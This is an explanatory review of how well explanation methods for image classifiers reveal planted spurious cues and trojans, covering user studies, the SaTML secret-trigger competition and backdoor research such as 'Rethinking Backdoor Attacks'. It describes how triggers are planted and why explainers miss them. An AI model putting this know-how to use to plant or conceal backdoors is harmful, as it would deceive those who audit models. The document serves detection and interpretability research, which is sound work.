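Training-example ranking finds the training images that most affect the network's error on a given image. If the network relies on tags, more of the top-ranked images for a tagged X-ray have tags. The user still has to start with a tagged X-ray and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

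### Would you deploy this network?

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned one about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

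| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Network with cue, no warning | Network with cue, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who received both the warning and concept activation gave the network with the cue a median rating below the midpoint. This supports the researchers' conclusion that none of the methods led unwarned people to reject such a network.

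Even without a warning, the explanations had some effect. People who saw only predictions rated the network with the cue 4, while people who saw any of the explanations rated it 3, a difference the study reports as statistically significant. People who saw training examples rated the normal network just as low. Those who saw maps or concept activation rated it one point higher than the network with the cue, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

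A deployment rating is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found the cue. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people judged a network fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who answered 3 may therefore have found the cue, and others may have been unsure.

### What carries over to synthesized images

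An attribution map can show only features that are in the image, so many maps look right even when the network relies on a shortcut. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out, a user who doesn't suspect a shortcut therefore has to inspect many maps. If the shortcut is a tag that appears in 5% of images, a random sample of 20 images has a 36% chance of containing no tags.

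The SpRAy method sorts large numbers of maps into clusters so that a person can examine one group at a time. In the reproducibility study, it performed poorly with complex features and with data in which very few images broke the correlation.

Explainers that optimize the input can show a tag that none of the user's images contains, because they synthesize their own images. But as with attribution maps, the user has to choose the right class to explain. Checking all five age groups in the hand task is easy, but checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes is a lot of work.

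The viewer must also notice the cue and name it. This may be especially hard for a cue like background blur, because viewers can easily mistake blur in a synthesized picture for a flaw in the method.

Sixt and colleagues tested whether people notice planted cues in counterfactual images. They invented two animals built from eight blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in leg position. They made the animals' colour and the shape of the blocks correlate with the class, and left the background unrelated to it. Changing the leg position flipped the network's prediction in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for the background. The network thus relied much less on colour and block shape than the networks in Adebayo and colleagues' study relied on their planted cues.

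The network was invertible, which means that one can run it backwards to turn its inner features into an image. It converts an image x into features z = φ(x) and calculates the score w·z + b. To make a counterfactual, the program adds a multiple of w to the features and runs the network backwards:

x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the score by exactly α(w·w). No search is necessary, and no separately trained generator can add its own habits to the picture.

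The 240 participants were given a list of attributes and judged whether each was relevant to the network, which is a recognition task. Some saw counterfactuals, some saw concept-based explanations, and some saw only 50 ordinary images sorted by the network's score. Overall, participants did about as well with counterfactuals as with the sorted images, although they identified some attributes more accurately with counterfactuals. They did worse with concept-based explanations than with the sorted images.

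This result shows that a counterfactual method should have to beat simply looking at the predictions. The sorted images are a strong baseline here because every image has a colour and a block shape, but they would not help find a trojan whose trigger never appears in them.

Feature visualizations have done no better in a related test. According to *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), people were only slightly better at judging which patch of an image matters most to part of a network with the visualizations than without them.

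### Four secret triggers

The SaTML competition came closest to testing whether input-optimizing explainers help people name an unknown cue. The network had twelve published trojans and four more whose triggers the organizers kept secret until the end. Entrants could use any method and had one guess per secret trojan. The table lists their guesses, taken from the report by Casper, Yun and colleagues, with wrong guesses in italics.

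| | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | *Christmas tree* |
| FEUD | Spoon | *Basket* | Chair | Potted plant |
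| SNAFUE | Spoon | *Barrel* | *White dog* | *Boxing gloves* |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs found all four triggers, Prototype Generation and FEUD each found three, and SNAFUE found one. These results are better than the earlier surveys might suggest, even though the triggers changed the network's answer in at most 40% of cases. The entrants were specialists with access to the whole network, whereas the survey participants saw only ten images for each trojan.

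For some of the wrong guesses, SNAFUE seems to have returned features that the network associates with the class for legitimate reasons. Boxing gloves go with a punching bag, and a barrel looks like a drum. The Christmas tree is closer to the correct answer, since it is also a plant that people keep indoors.

### Ranking words instead of optimizing images

TextCAVs, one of the two entries with a perfect score, does not optimize an input. Nicolson, Gal and Noble (2024) developed it from concept activation so that a user can test a concept by typing a word instead of collecting images.

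CLIP can represent both images and text as lists of numbers. The researchers passed the same images through CLIP and the network under study, then trained a linear function h to convert CLIP's numbers into the network's activations. Applying h to CLIP's numbers for a word c gives a direction in the network's activations:

v_c = h(CLIP(c))

In the last layer before the output, the score of class k is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w_k. The network's sensitivity to the word is therefore

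S(c, k) = w_k · v_c

and calculating it requires no image. The program can test thousands of words this way and rank them.

On an ordinary ImageNet network, the top words for "bullfrog" almost all name frogs, toads and turtles. A trigger would have to compete with these words, as it does with ordinary features in feature visualization. For the competition, TextCAVs therefore ranked words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them than a clean one. Suppose that, for "lawn mower", the word "grass" scores 4.0 in both networks, while "spoon" scores 1.5 in the trojaned one and 0.1 in the clean one (invented numbers). "Spoon" then ranks above "grass", despite its lower sensitivity, because its difference is 1.4 and that of "grass" is 0.

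This partly overcomes the weakness that Adebayo and colleagues found in concept activation. The user no longer has to think of the tag if a program has included it in a long list of words. A cue missing from the list, or one with no simple name, would still go undetected.

Nicolson and colleagues also planted a spurious cue in chest X-rays by removing every training image that showed a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or pacemaker. They then ranked 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports by how sensitive the network was to them. For collapsed lung, 44 of the top 50 sentences mentioned support devices and 2 were about the disease. For a network trained on the full data, the counts were 13 and 28.

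The top five sentences for the biased network were all about devices, so a doctor might well have named the cue without seeing the other network. But Nicolson and colleagues labelled the sentences themselves, and they knew which cue had been planted. They also didn't measure the network's reliance on devices by adding devices to images. Its scores are consistent with such reliance, since it did worse than the standard network on the ordinary test images (an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.73) but reached 0.81 on test images with the planted bias.

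### What the entrants already knew

The competition entrants did not have a list of options, but the organizers told them which class each secret trojan produced. Without this information, a TextCAVs user who checked the top five words for every class would have to read 5,000 words. A user of an image-based method with ten images per class would have to look at 10,000 images.

The entrants also knew that every secret trigger was a natural object, so they could ignore styles, the hardest triggers to recognize. The published natural-object triggers were a fork and three foods, so everyday objects were an obvious guess. All five entries found the spoon, perhaps partly because a fork had already been used.

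Both entries with perfect scores also relied on a clean network for comparison, which a real user might not have.

Finally, the entrants knew that each of the four classes had a trojan, so the results don't show how often an expert using the same methods would report a trigger that doesn't exist. The competition also lacked a control entry from someone with the same information but no explainer. Such a person could paste photographs of common objects into test images and count how often the network answered "lawn mower". If that person also found the spoon, the explainers would deserve less credit for its discovery.

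### Programs that name the cue themselves

Two more recent systems use AI models to propose names for a cue. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) combines this with an optimized input. It searches for words to complete a sentence so that an image generator, prompted with that sentence, produces pictures the classifier assigns strongly to a chosen class. To choose the words, it passes a signal back from the classifier through the image generator. This signal was too weak on its own, so the researchers added an objective that favours words that have worked well so far. A model that handles both images and text then looks for common features in the pictures and writes a report on the classifier's possible biases.

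Carnemolla and colleagues' program gets no list of cues and no training images, so it has to name the cues for a chosen class itself. They report that it describes biases better than earlier methods. Their test data sets include the standard bird photographs, in which most waterbirds have water behind them. But this bias is well known, so a language model might suggest it without learning it from the pictures. Running the program on a reference network that doesn't rely on the background would show whether it reports the bias anyway.

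A study with 100 people compared DEXTER's pictures and those of an older method against attribution maps. People more often saw a match in meaning or context with DEXTER, and in shape, texture or colour with the older method. DEXTER searches through words, so it probably favours cues that are easy to name, which would help with a spoon but perhaps not with a subtle texture. The study did not ask people to name a planted cue.

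In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) used an agent called SAIA, which chooses images by reasoning about earlier results rather than optimizing them with gradients. A language model proposes an attribute that a classifier might rely on, then requests new or edited images to test the idea. For example, it might change the colour of a suit and check whether the classifier's score for "suit" changes. When the model reaches a conclusion, a second copy writes prompts for images that should score high or low if the conclusion is right. If the scores don't separate clearly enough, the agent starts another round.

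The researchers tested it on 130 simulated classifiers, each of which combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For example, a bird classifier that relies on beaches gives the full score to a bird on a beach and a reduced score to a bird elsewhere. This design makes it certain which cue each classifier relies on, but the cue is a separate rule added from outside, while in a trained network it may be mixed up with legitimate features.

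A language model given the right answers chose SAIA's descriptions over those of three simpler approaches 59% to 62% of the time when the network relied strongly on the planted cue. This is a modest improvement, since 50% would mean no difference.

The researchers also built ten classifiers with two cues each. Five needed both cues for a high score, and SAIA named both cues for four of them. For the other five, either cue was enough, and SAIA named both for only one, probably because it stopped after finding one cue. A network that uses both a disease and a hospital tag resembles this harder kind. An investigator who sees that the disease affects the score may stop there and never find the tag.

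SAIA's descriptions also predicted scores less accurately when the bias ran against expectations, as in an apron classifier that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's assumptions limit the ideas it tests. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so its scores may understate what a current agent could do. A newer model will still have assumptions about which biases are likely, and it may not test for a cue that falls outside them.

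### How strong is the evidence of missed shortcuts?

There is good evidence that attribution maps and ordinary concept activation can miss a cue that nobody suspects, because they can detect a cue only if it is in the images or among the concepts that the user tests.

The evidence about input-optimizing explainers is much weaker and is mixed. People could not reliably pick a style trigger from eight options after seeing synthesized images, so they would almost certainly fail to name one without a list of options. In the four image-based competition entries, 11 of 16 guesses about natural objects were correct, but the entrants knew the class and the type of trigger. The secret triggers were all trojans, so these guesses provide little evidence about spurious cues such as water behind a bird.

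A more direct test would show people synthesized images from several networks, only some of which rely on a planted cue, and ask them to write down anything suspicious. The researchers would keep the class and type of cue secret and count invented cues as well as missed ones. They would also show a second group only the networks' predictions, as Sixt and colleagues did, to measure how much the images add.

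## When a cue is missed or invented, is the network or the explainer responsible?

Someone who studies a synthesized image and reports nothing suspicious may have overlooked the cue, or the image may not contain it. An input-optimizing explainer maximizes s(x′) − λR(x′), the network's response to an image minus a weighted penalty from the explainer's prior. Whether the cue appears in the image therefore depends on both the network's response and the penalty.

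### The condition for a cue to appear

Let x₀ be the best image the search could make without the cue, and x_c the best it could make with it. The image with the cue wins if

s(x_c) − λR(x_c) > s(x₀) − λR(x₀)

which is the same as

s(x_c) − s(x₀) > λ[ R(x_c) − R(x₀) ]

The gain in the network's response must exceed the added penalty. If the explainer uses a generator, the generator must also be able to produce x_c, because the search covers only images the generator can produce.

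The invented X-ray network from the second section relies on a hospital tag. Suppose its best pre-puberty image without a tag has a response of 10 and a penalty of 4, and its best image with a tag has a response of 13 and a penalty of 6. These numbers are also invented, and for simplicity the same two images are best at both settings of λ.

| Weight λ | Total without the tag | Total with the tag | Result |
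|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 13 − 6 = 7 | Tag appears |
| 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 | 13 − 12 = 1 | No tag |

The tag adds 3 to the response and 2 to the penalty, so it appears whenever λ is below 1.5. The network and its reliance on the tag are the same in both rows. A user who chose λ = 2 would see a child's hand with no tag and might conclude that the network ignores tags.

In the benchmark by Casper and colleagues, nearly everyone identified the smiley emoji from the CPPN images of the class output, but not from the Fourier images. Only the image representation differed, so the explainer was responsible for the miss.

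The search for a counterfactual image favors the lowest-penalty edit that changes the prediction, even if another edit would change the network's response much more.

### Why a search misses a cue

A generator trained only on untagged X-rays has probably not learned to draw a tag, in which case no latent code will produce one, however strongly the network would respond to it. An experimenter can check this without the network by searching for the latent code that best reproduces a tagged X-ray. If the closest match lacks the tag, the generator probably can't draw it, and the explainer's failure to show the tag is not evidence of whether the network uses it.

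A penalty may suppress the cue even if the generator can draw it. Different penalties suppress different cues. Three possible changes to a black greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels illustrate this. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Cue | Sum of pixel changes | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| White square, 10 by 10 pixels | 100 | 40 |
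| Ten separate white lines, each 1 by 10 pixels | 100 | 220 |
| Whole picture brighter by 0.01 | 502 | 0 |

A penalty on the sum of pixel changes is largest for the faint brightening, which a person would hardly notice, while a penalty on total variation is largest for the lines and doesn't penalize the brightening at all. Printed letters consist mostly of thin lines, so an explainer that favours smooth pictures might turn a tag into a pale smudge or leave it out. Calling a prior "weak" or "strong" is therefore incomplete without saying which cues it affects.

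A stronger feature can also reduce how much the cue changes the network's output. In an invented example, a two-class network computes a score and converts it to a probability of "pre-puberty" with 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The score starts at −2, small bones raise it by 4, and a tag raises it by 3. On its own, the tag raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.73. If the picture already has small bones, the tag raises it only from 0.88 to 0.99. If the tag adds 0.2 to the penalty, a search that has already drawn the bones will leave the tag out.

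Maximizing the raw score avoids this problem, since the tag adds 3 either way, but features can still displace one another in the picture. Tagade and Rumbelow were maximizing the raw class score when they found that natural features obscured the trojans in the SaTML competition.

Finally, the search may stop at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though a very different image would do better. If the network responds only to a complete tag, the first few pixels of one add to the penalty without raising the network's output. The search therefore erases them and never reaches the complete tag, which would have given a higher total.

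An experimenter can check whether this has happened by starting the search from an image that already has the cue. If the cue survives and the total is higher than in the ordinary run, the search was at fault and more starting points may help. If the search removes the cue, the objective does not favour it, and a better optimizer would probably miss it too. The second result occurred in the 2023 language-model competition, where searches that began at a planted phrase often moved away from it because other phrases worked at least as well.

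### How an explainer invents a cue

The same inequality explains false hits. If the network's response doesn't depend on the tag, the left side is zero when a tag is added. The tag can still appear in the optimized input if it lowers the penalty, because the right side is then negative.

A generator can have this effect without any explicit penalty. Suppose nearly all the pre-puberty X-rays in its training data had tags. Most latent codes that produce small bones will then also produce a tag. The search moves towards small bones because the network responds to them, and the resulting image will usually contain a tag too.

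Some explainers sample images in proportion to exp(s(x′)) × exp(−λR(x′)) instead of looking for a single best image. For these, the two sources of a cue can be compared directly:

odds of a tag = (odds of a tag without the network) × e^g

where g is the amount by which a tag raises the network's response, taken to be the same in every picture. Suppose one generator draws a tag in half of its pre-puberty pictures, and the network's response rises by 2.2 when there is a tag. The odds are 1 × e^2.2, or about 9 to 1, so about 90% of the pictures have tags. Now suppose another generator draws a tag in 90% of its pictures and the network ignores tags. The odds are 9 × 1, and again 90% of the pictures have tags. Nobody could tell from the two sets of pictures which network relies on the tag.

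Rodríguez and colleagues warn that a generator trained on biased data can be expected to produce biased counterfactuals. False hits can also occur without a planted correlation. In their smile experiment, all three methods sometimes changed the gender for the unbiased classifier.

### Crossing two networks with two generators

An experimenter can separate the network's contribution from the generator's by training two of each. One network relies on the cue and the other ignores it. One generator learns from images in which the cue accompanies the label, and the other from images in which the cue is equally common with every label. The second generator's training images need to include the cue because a generator trained without the cue may be unable to draw it, and the test would then record a miss whatever the network does.

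The experimenter then runs the explainer on all four combinations and counts how often the cue appears.

| Network | Cue and label in the generator's data | If the cue appears often | If the cue rarely appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the cue | Unrelated | The network is the likely source | The explainer misses the cue |
| Relies on the cue | Correlated | Either could be the source | The explainer misses the cue despite the generator's bias |
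| Ignores the cue | Unrelated | Another part of the method adds it, or the oracle is wrong | This is the result to hope for |
| Ignores the cue | Correlated | The generator invents the cue | The generator's bias does little harm |

The smile experiment covers three of the combinations. DiVE used the same generator, trained without the planted bias, for both classifiers. It changed the gender more often for the classifier that relies on gender, by 12 percentage points when the target was "smiling" and by 29 when it was "not smiling". These increases must come from the classifier, apart from chance differences between training runs. (Smiling and gender are not quite unrelated in ordinary celebrity photographs, but the natural link runs against the planted one.)

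With PE, the increases were 5 and 27 points, but its generator is trained on the same data as the classifier, so both changed together. Separating their effects would require using the generator trained on smiling men and unsmiling women to explain the classifier that ignores gender, a combination the smile experiment did not include. PE's rates for the biased classifier were no higher than DiVE's, so there is no sign that its generator invented many gender changes, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to rule this out.

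The trojan benchmark covers only the first row of the table. Casper and colleagues planted the link between forks and cicadas in the classifier's training data, so RFLA-Perturb's generator could not have learned it. When people recognize a fork in the images for "cicada", the link probably comes from the network. But all ten surveys used images from the trojaned network, so they don't show how many people would have chosen "fork" after seeing images from a clean one.

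The rate for random guessing is a poor substitute for that comparison, because images that don't show the trigger can still push people towards or away from an answer, as RFLA-Gen's images did with the fork.

Testing an explainer that has no generator requires only two networks, because its penalties contain no correlations learned from data. Denain and Steinhardt run this kind of test when they compare corrupted networks with reference models.

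### Letters that the generator had never seen

Rodríguez and colleagues also tested DiVE on a letter classifier, this time keeping the generator further away from the classifier's data. They used Synbols, a program that draws characters, to make 100,000 black-and-white images of 32 by 32 pixels. The images showed 48 Latin letters, including accented ones, in more than 1,000 fonts.

The generator learned from 32 of the letters. The classifier had to recognize the other 16, which included c, h, k and ô. To plant the font as a spurious cue for these 16, the researchers trained a separate network to recognize fonts, used it to sort the fonts into 16 groups by similarity, and assigned one group to each letter. The letter h, for example, appeared in heavy display fonts such as Alfa Slab One, and â appeared in narrow ones such as PT Sans Narrow. The classifier could therefore recognize an h by its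 thick strokes without learning its shape.

A counterfactual succeeded if the classifier predicted a new letter while the oracle still predicted the original one. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, DiVE found such counterfactuals even for letters that its generator had not been trained on. It did better than xGEM+, and the versions of DiVE that held the most influential latent numbers fixed did best, as they had in the tests on faces.

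The generator could not have learned which font went with h, because its training data contained no h. It could still draw one, presumably because h shares strokes with letters such as n and b. A generator can therefore be useful without having learned the planted correlation, so a control with an unbiased generator is practical.

DiVE's successes are weaker evidence that it recovered the font cue, because the measure counts any change that confuses the classifier but not the oracle. An odd distortion of the letter would qualify, just as thicker strokes would. Counting how often the counterfactual moved towards the target letter's group of fonts would be more direct. Comparison with a second classifier, trained on the same letters in mixed fonts, would show how many of these successes are unrelated to the planted cue.

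### Do optimized images activate the same paths as photographs?

Not every network has a planted cue. Geirhos and colleagues compare visualizations with photographs, a test that doesn't need one. They assume that a picture explaining how a network handles photographs of cats should activate roughly the same internal units as those photographs.

They ran it on Inception-V1, an image classifier with 138 layers and sublayers. They chose ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten feature visualizations of each class's output. At every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for two images, which is high if the same units tend to be the most active for both. Comparing all the photographs in the ImageNet validation set would have taken about 1,800 years, so they used a sample.

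They then placed the visualizations on a scale between two baselines:

similarity = (v − d) / (c − d)

Here v is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, c is the average between two photographs of the same class, and d is the average between photographs of different classes. With invented values of 0.30 for c, 0.10 for d and 0.12 for v, the similarity is 0.1. A similarity of 1 means that a visualization of a cat activates the layer as a photograph of a cat does, and 0 means that it has no more in common with cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza has.

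The similarity stayed close to 0 until roughly the last third of the network, then rose in the layers closer to the output, which the search had maximized. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern. The low similarity extended into layers that are thought to respond to parts of objects, beyond the earliest layers, where differences might be harmless because those layers respond to simple things like edges.

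To test whether any unfamiliar image would fail, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class still resembled each other much more than the visualizations resembled photographs. An ordinary change of data set is therefore not enough to explain the result, but unfamiliarity could still explain it if optimized images are much stranger than any photograph.

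The test covers one network and one standard visualization method, and it evaluates the whole picture rather than the cue. A visualization with an unnatural background might fail the test at most of the network's layers and still show a smiley emoji clearly enough for people to identify the trigger.

An explainer that passes the test can also mislead, as Geirhos and colleagues explain with an example. In the training data, all the cows stand on grass, and a unit in the network responds to the grass and ignores the cows. If the explainer produces a realistic cow on grass, the picture will activate the network much as a photograph does. The viewer will wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows, because the explainer's prior added the cow.

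### What the strongest response leaves out

Geirhos and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that applies even to a perfect search. They consider how well a user can predict a unit's response to a new image if the user knows exactly which images produce the unit's highest and lowest responses, and what those responses are.

A guess halfway between the highest and lowest responses is never wrong by more than half the range. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images guarantees a smaller error. The proof needs only two functions of a single number between 0 and 1, both of which small neural networks can compute. One stays at its minimum until 0.5 and then rises to its maximum at 1, while the other rises to its maximum by 0.5 and stays there. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so a user who knows only the extremes cannot tell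 them apart. But at 0.5 one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any prediction must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

This limits what a picture can reveal about a network's reliance on a cue, even when the picture shows the cue. For example, one network might add 5 to its score for small bones and 3 for a tag, while another adds 8 if both are present and nothing otherwise. Both give 8 to a small-boned hand with a tag and 0 to an image with neither feature, so an ideal visualization could show the same tagged hand for both. Without the tag, the same hand gets 5 from the first network and 0 from the second. Only an intervention, such as removing the tag, would reveal this difference.

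The proof concerns the worst case, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces networks that mislead the user. In an earlier experiment they discuss, people using visualizations did better than chance at predicting which of two photographs would activate a unit strongly, but the photographs were extreme cases, which made the task easier.

The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. The researchers examined this with 84 units whose visualizations people had already tried to use. People did somewhat better with units for which the first steps of the search followed a straighter path (a correlation of 0.36). A second measure of straightness showed no relationship, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

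Someone with access to a network can also alter its visualizations on purpose.

### Should the prior be weak or strong?

If the prior can both hide and invent cues, one response is to use as little of it as possible. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) report that their lightly regularized images produce natural activation paths, and they offer this as an answer to the claim that feature visualizations cannot be trusted. They also report that the images revealed spurious correlations that networks had learned. In the competition report by Casper, Yun and colleagues, Tagade and Rumbelow say they want to avoid details that look sensible but may not reflect what the network has learned. The organizers add that such a weak prior may be especially suitable for showing uncommon features.

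The argument for a strong prior is that users will miss a cue they can't recognize, even if the image shows it faithfully. Tagade and Rumbelow concede that stronger priors could make features easier to recognize. The survey results support this for natural objects, since people recognized far more of them from RFLA-Perturb's generated patches than from adversarial patches.

Natural activation paths are not a good reason to prefer a weak prior, because a generator that draws photorealistic cows would probably produce natural paths too, whether or not the network responds to cows. Planted cues provide a better comparison, but so far Prototype Generation, which uses a weak prior, and FEUD, which uses a strong one, have done equally well on the secret triggers. Showing people the output of many priors at once is not enough either, since this barely raised recognition in the original benchmark.

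Changing the strength of the prior and watching a particular cue seems more useful. In the X-ray example, the network's response to the tag keeps the tag in the picture at every λ below 1.5. If the network ignored tags, a tag would appear only because the penalty favoured it, and that advantage would vanish as λ approached zero. An investigator could therefore start with a strong prior to get a readable picture, then weaken it in stages. A cue that fades early probably came from the prior. The method stops working once the pictures turn to noise. It also can't reveal, at any λ, a cue that the generator adds through its latent code, so the investigator has to replace the generator to detect one.

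## What can planted ground truth validate, and what can it not?

Suppose an explainer draws no hospital tag for a network that relies on tags. This result concerns one explainer, one cue and one network. Experimenters usually want a broader conclusion, namely that the explainer would also miss shortcuts that nobody planted. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- The network relies on the cue.
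- The explainer had a fair chance to show it.
- The judge, whether a person or a program, could have recognized it.
- Planted cues resemble the shortcuts that networks learn by accident.

If one of these premises is false, the explainer may not have caused the miss, or the miss may not matter outside the laboratory. A success is easier to interpret. If people see the tag in images from this network but not in images from a reference model, the first three premises have held well enough, and only the tag's resemblance to natural shortcuts remains in doubt.

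### Could the explainer have passed?

The trojans that Casper and colleagues planted satisfy the first premise, since each trigger redirects the network in a measured share of cases. The evidence for Denain and Steinhardt's networks is uneven. Their trojaned networks fail on nearly every image with the trigger. For the spurious-cue networks, they report how planting the number affected accuracy on ordinary photographs without the number. The effect is large for the network trained with a number on every image but almost absent for the other three, so it remains uncertain whether those three rely on the number.

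Caricatures detected none of the networks trained without one class. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a class hardly changes the features a network learns, because classes share most of their features. If so, a Caricature that looks normal is correct, but the test counts it as a miss.

How fairly a planted cue tests an explainer depends partly on what the explainer can produce. Methods that paste a patch into a photograph were unlikely to reproduce a style that covers the whole picture. Casper and colleagues made the test of SNAFUE fairer by including the four patch triggers among its candidate images, so the two triggers it still missed count against it.

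Experimenters could check the judges by showing them photographs that contain the real trigger and asking the same multiple-choice question. If people failed to recognize elephant skin even then, the question would be too hard. Otherwise, the problem would be the synthesized images. The survey's attention check doesn't do this, because it used a different image with an obvious answer.

### Is a failed test strong evidence?

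Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy, so they treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough but draw no strong conclusion from a pass. Casper and colleagues also suspect that finding trojans is much easier than finding real faults, but they say it is unclear how much failing their benchmark counts against a tool.

The argument about easy tests comes down to probabilities. The table uses invented numbers for a good method and a poor one.

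| Test | Good method passes | Poor method passes | Evidence from a failure | Evidence from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 8 to 1 for "poor" | 1.6 to 1 for "good" |
| Hard | 30% | 5% | 1.4 to 1 for "poor" | 6 to 1 for "good" |

The poor method fails the easy test 40% of the time and the good one 5%, so a failure is eight times as likely to come from the poor method. Both methods usually fail the hard test, so failing it is only weak evidence that a method is poor.

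The reference models are uniform, which supports the view that the detection test is easy. They differ only in their random seed, and Denain and Steinhardt cite earlier work in which ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.001 across seeds.

However, the detection test uses photographs without the cue. A method can accurately show how a network handles an ordinary photograph of a dog without showing what the network would do if a trigger were present. A good method might therefore fail this test much more than 5% of the time. The localization test includes the cue, so a failure there is stronger evidence against a method. The trojaned network changes its answer when a trigger appears, yet most Caricature layers barely reflected the difference.

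If trojans are easier to find than real faults, failing to find them should count heavily against a tool. Casper and colleagues are cautious because their benchmark covers only three types of trigger and twelve trojans, and because the results may depend on how they designed the multiple-choice questions. A tool can also do badly for reasons unrelated to how hard trojans are to find. For example, Prototype Generation came last of the four competition entries when strangers judged its pictures, but its designers used it to name three of the four secret triggers.

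Failure is therefore good evidence that the nine methods in the original benchmark do not reliably reveal a style trigger to an untrained viewer. It does not show that the methods have no value, since several of them helped people recognize objects in the same survey.

### What the answer key leaves out

Planting a cue gives the experimenter one known fact about a network that also uses many other features. The experimenter can therefore count how often an explainer misses the cue. But if the explainer's image shows something else, the experimenter can't tell from the planted cue whether the network uses that feature or the explainer invented it.

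In the competition's secret round, the entrant who used SNAFUE guessed that a white dog made the network answer "coho salmon", but the trigger was a chair. SNAFUE keeps the patches that most increase the probability of the target class when pasted into photographs, so the pictures of white dogs probably did push the network towards "coho salmon", if only slightly. The guess may therefore have described a real effect on the network even though it missed the trojan.

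Networks can have triggers that nobody planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that inserting a tennis ball into a photograph of something else can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite a study in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made a classifier more likely to label them "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues also planted a trojan themselves by pasting computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other photographs then made the network more likely to classify them as "cat".

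Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature. The word "planted" describes how a feature got into the data, not how the network uses it.

Testing whether an unplanted feature is real requires the same kind of intervention that confirmed the planted one. An investigator names the feature, pastes real photographs of it into images that lack it, and counts how many predictions change to the class in question. Synthesized patches are unsuitable because they may change predictions through a pattern that people don't notice. The investigator then repeats the test with unrelated patches of the same size, since covering part of an image can also change the prediction.

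Casper and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a network without planted trojans. They knew of nine earlier cases in which researchers had fooled an ImageNet classifier by pasting one natural image into another, and SNAFUE found working patches for all nine. In most cases, the patches showed features similar to those the earlier researchers had identified. They measured success as the share of patched photographs that the network assigned to the target class, minus the share it assigned there without the patch.

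Even a patch that works may not identify the feature. For one pair of dog breeds, the successful patches included brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The investigator would have to test each separately to learn which matter.

With such checks, a study could report how many of an explainer's findings are real, as well as how many planted cues the explainer missed. Ha and Bender ran such a check on a single feature by adding glasses to photographs and measuring the change in estimated age.

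### Do planted cues resemble natural shortcuts?

If a trigger is just another feature, an explainer that finds planted features should also find natural ones that are similar in the ways that affect the search. Those ways include how the feature entered the data, how strongly the network responds to it, and what it looks like.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of spurious correlations. World-induced correlations, such as the one between waterbirds and water, exist outside the data set. Sampling-induced correlations come from how people collected the images, for example when only the pictures of waterbirds carry a photographer's signature. Planted cues belong to the second group and are intentional.

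This difference matters for explainers that use a generator. A generator trained on ordinary photographs cannot have learned a planted link, such as the one between forks and cicadas, but it has learned that waterbirds are usually on water. If the explainer draws a lake for "waterbird", the lake may come from the generator or from the network being explained. Planted-cue tests avoid this ambiguity, so they probably make tracing a feature to the network look easier than it is with world-induced shortcuts.

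### How strong is a trojan?

Casper and colleagues cite the work of Khaddaj and colleagues for the claim that networks learn trojans unusually strongly. That work defines the strength of a feature by the effect of adding one more training image that contains it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the network's average output on images with the feature after the network has trained on k such images. The output measures how clearly the network favours the image's label in the training set, which for a triggered image is usually the attacker's label.

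Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. To test this, they made eight versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and planted trojans in each version in a different way. For each version, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the data. They used estimated feature strength to separate training images with the trigger from those without it. The AUC was at least 0.97 in seven of the eight versions, which they consider support for the assumption.

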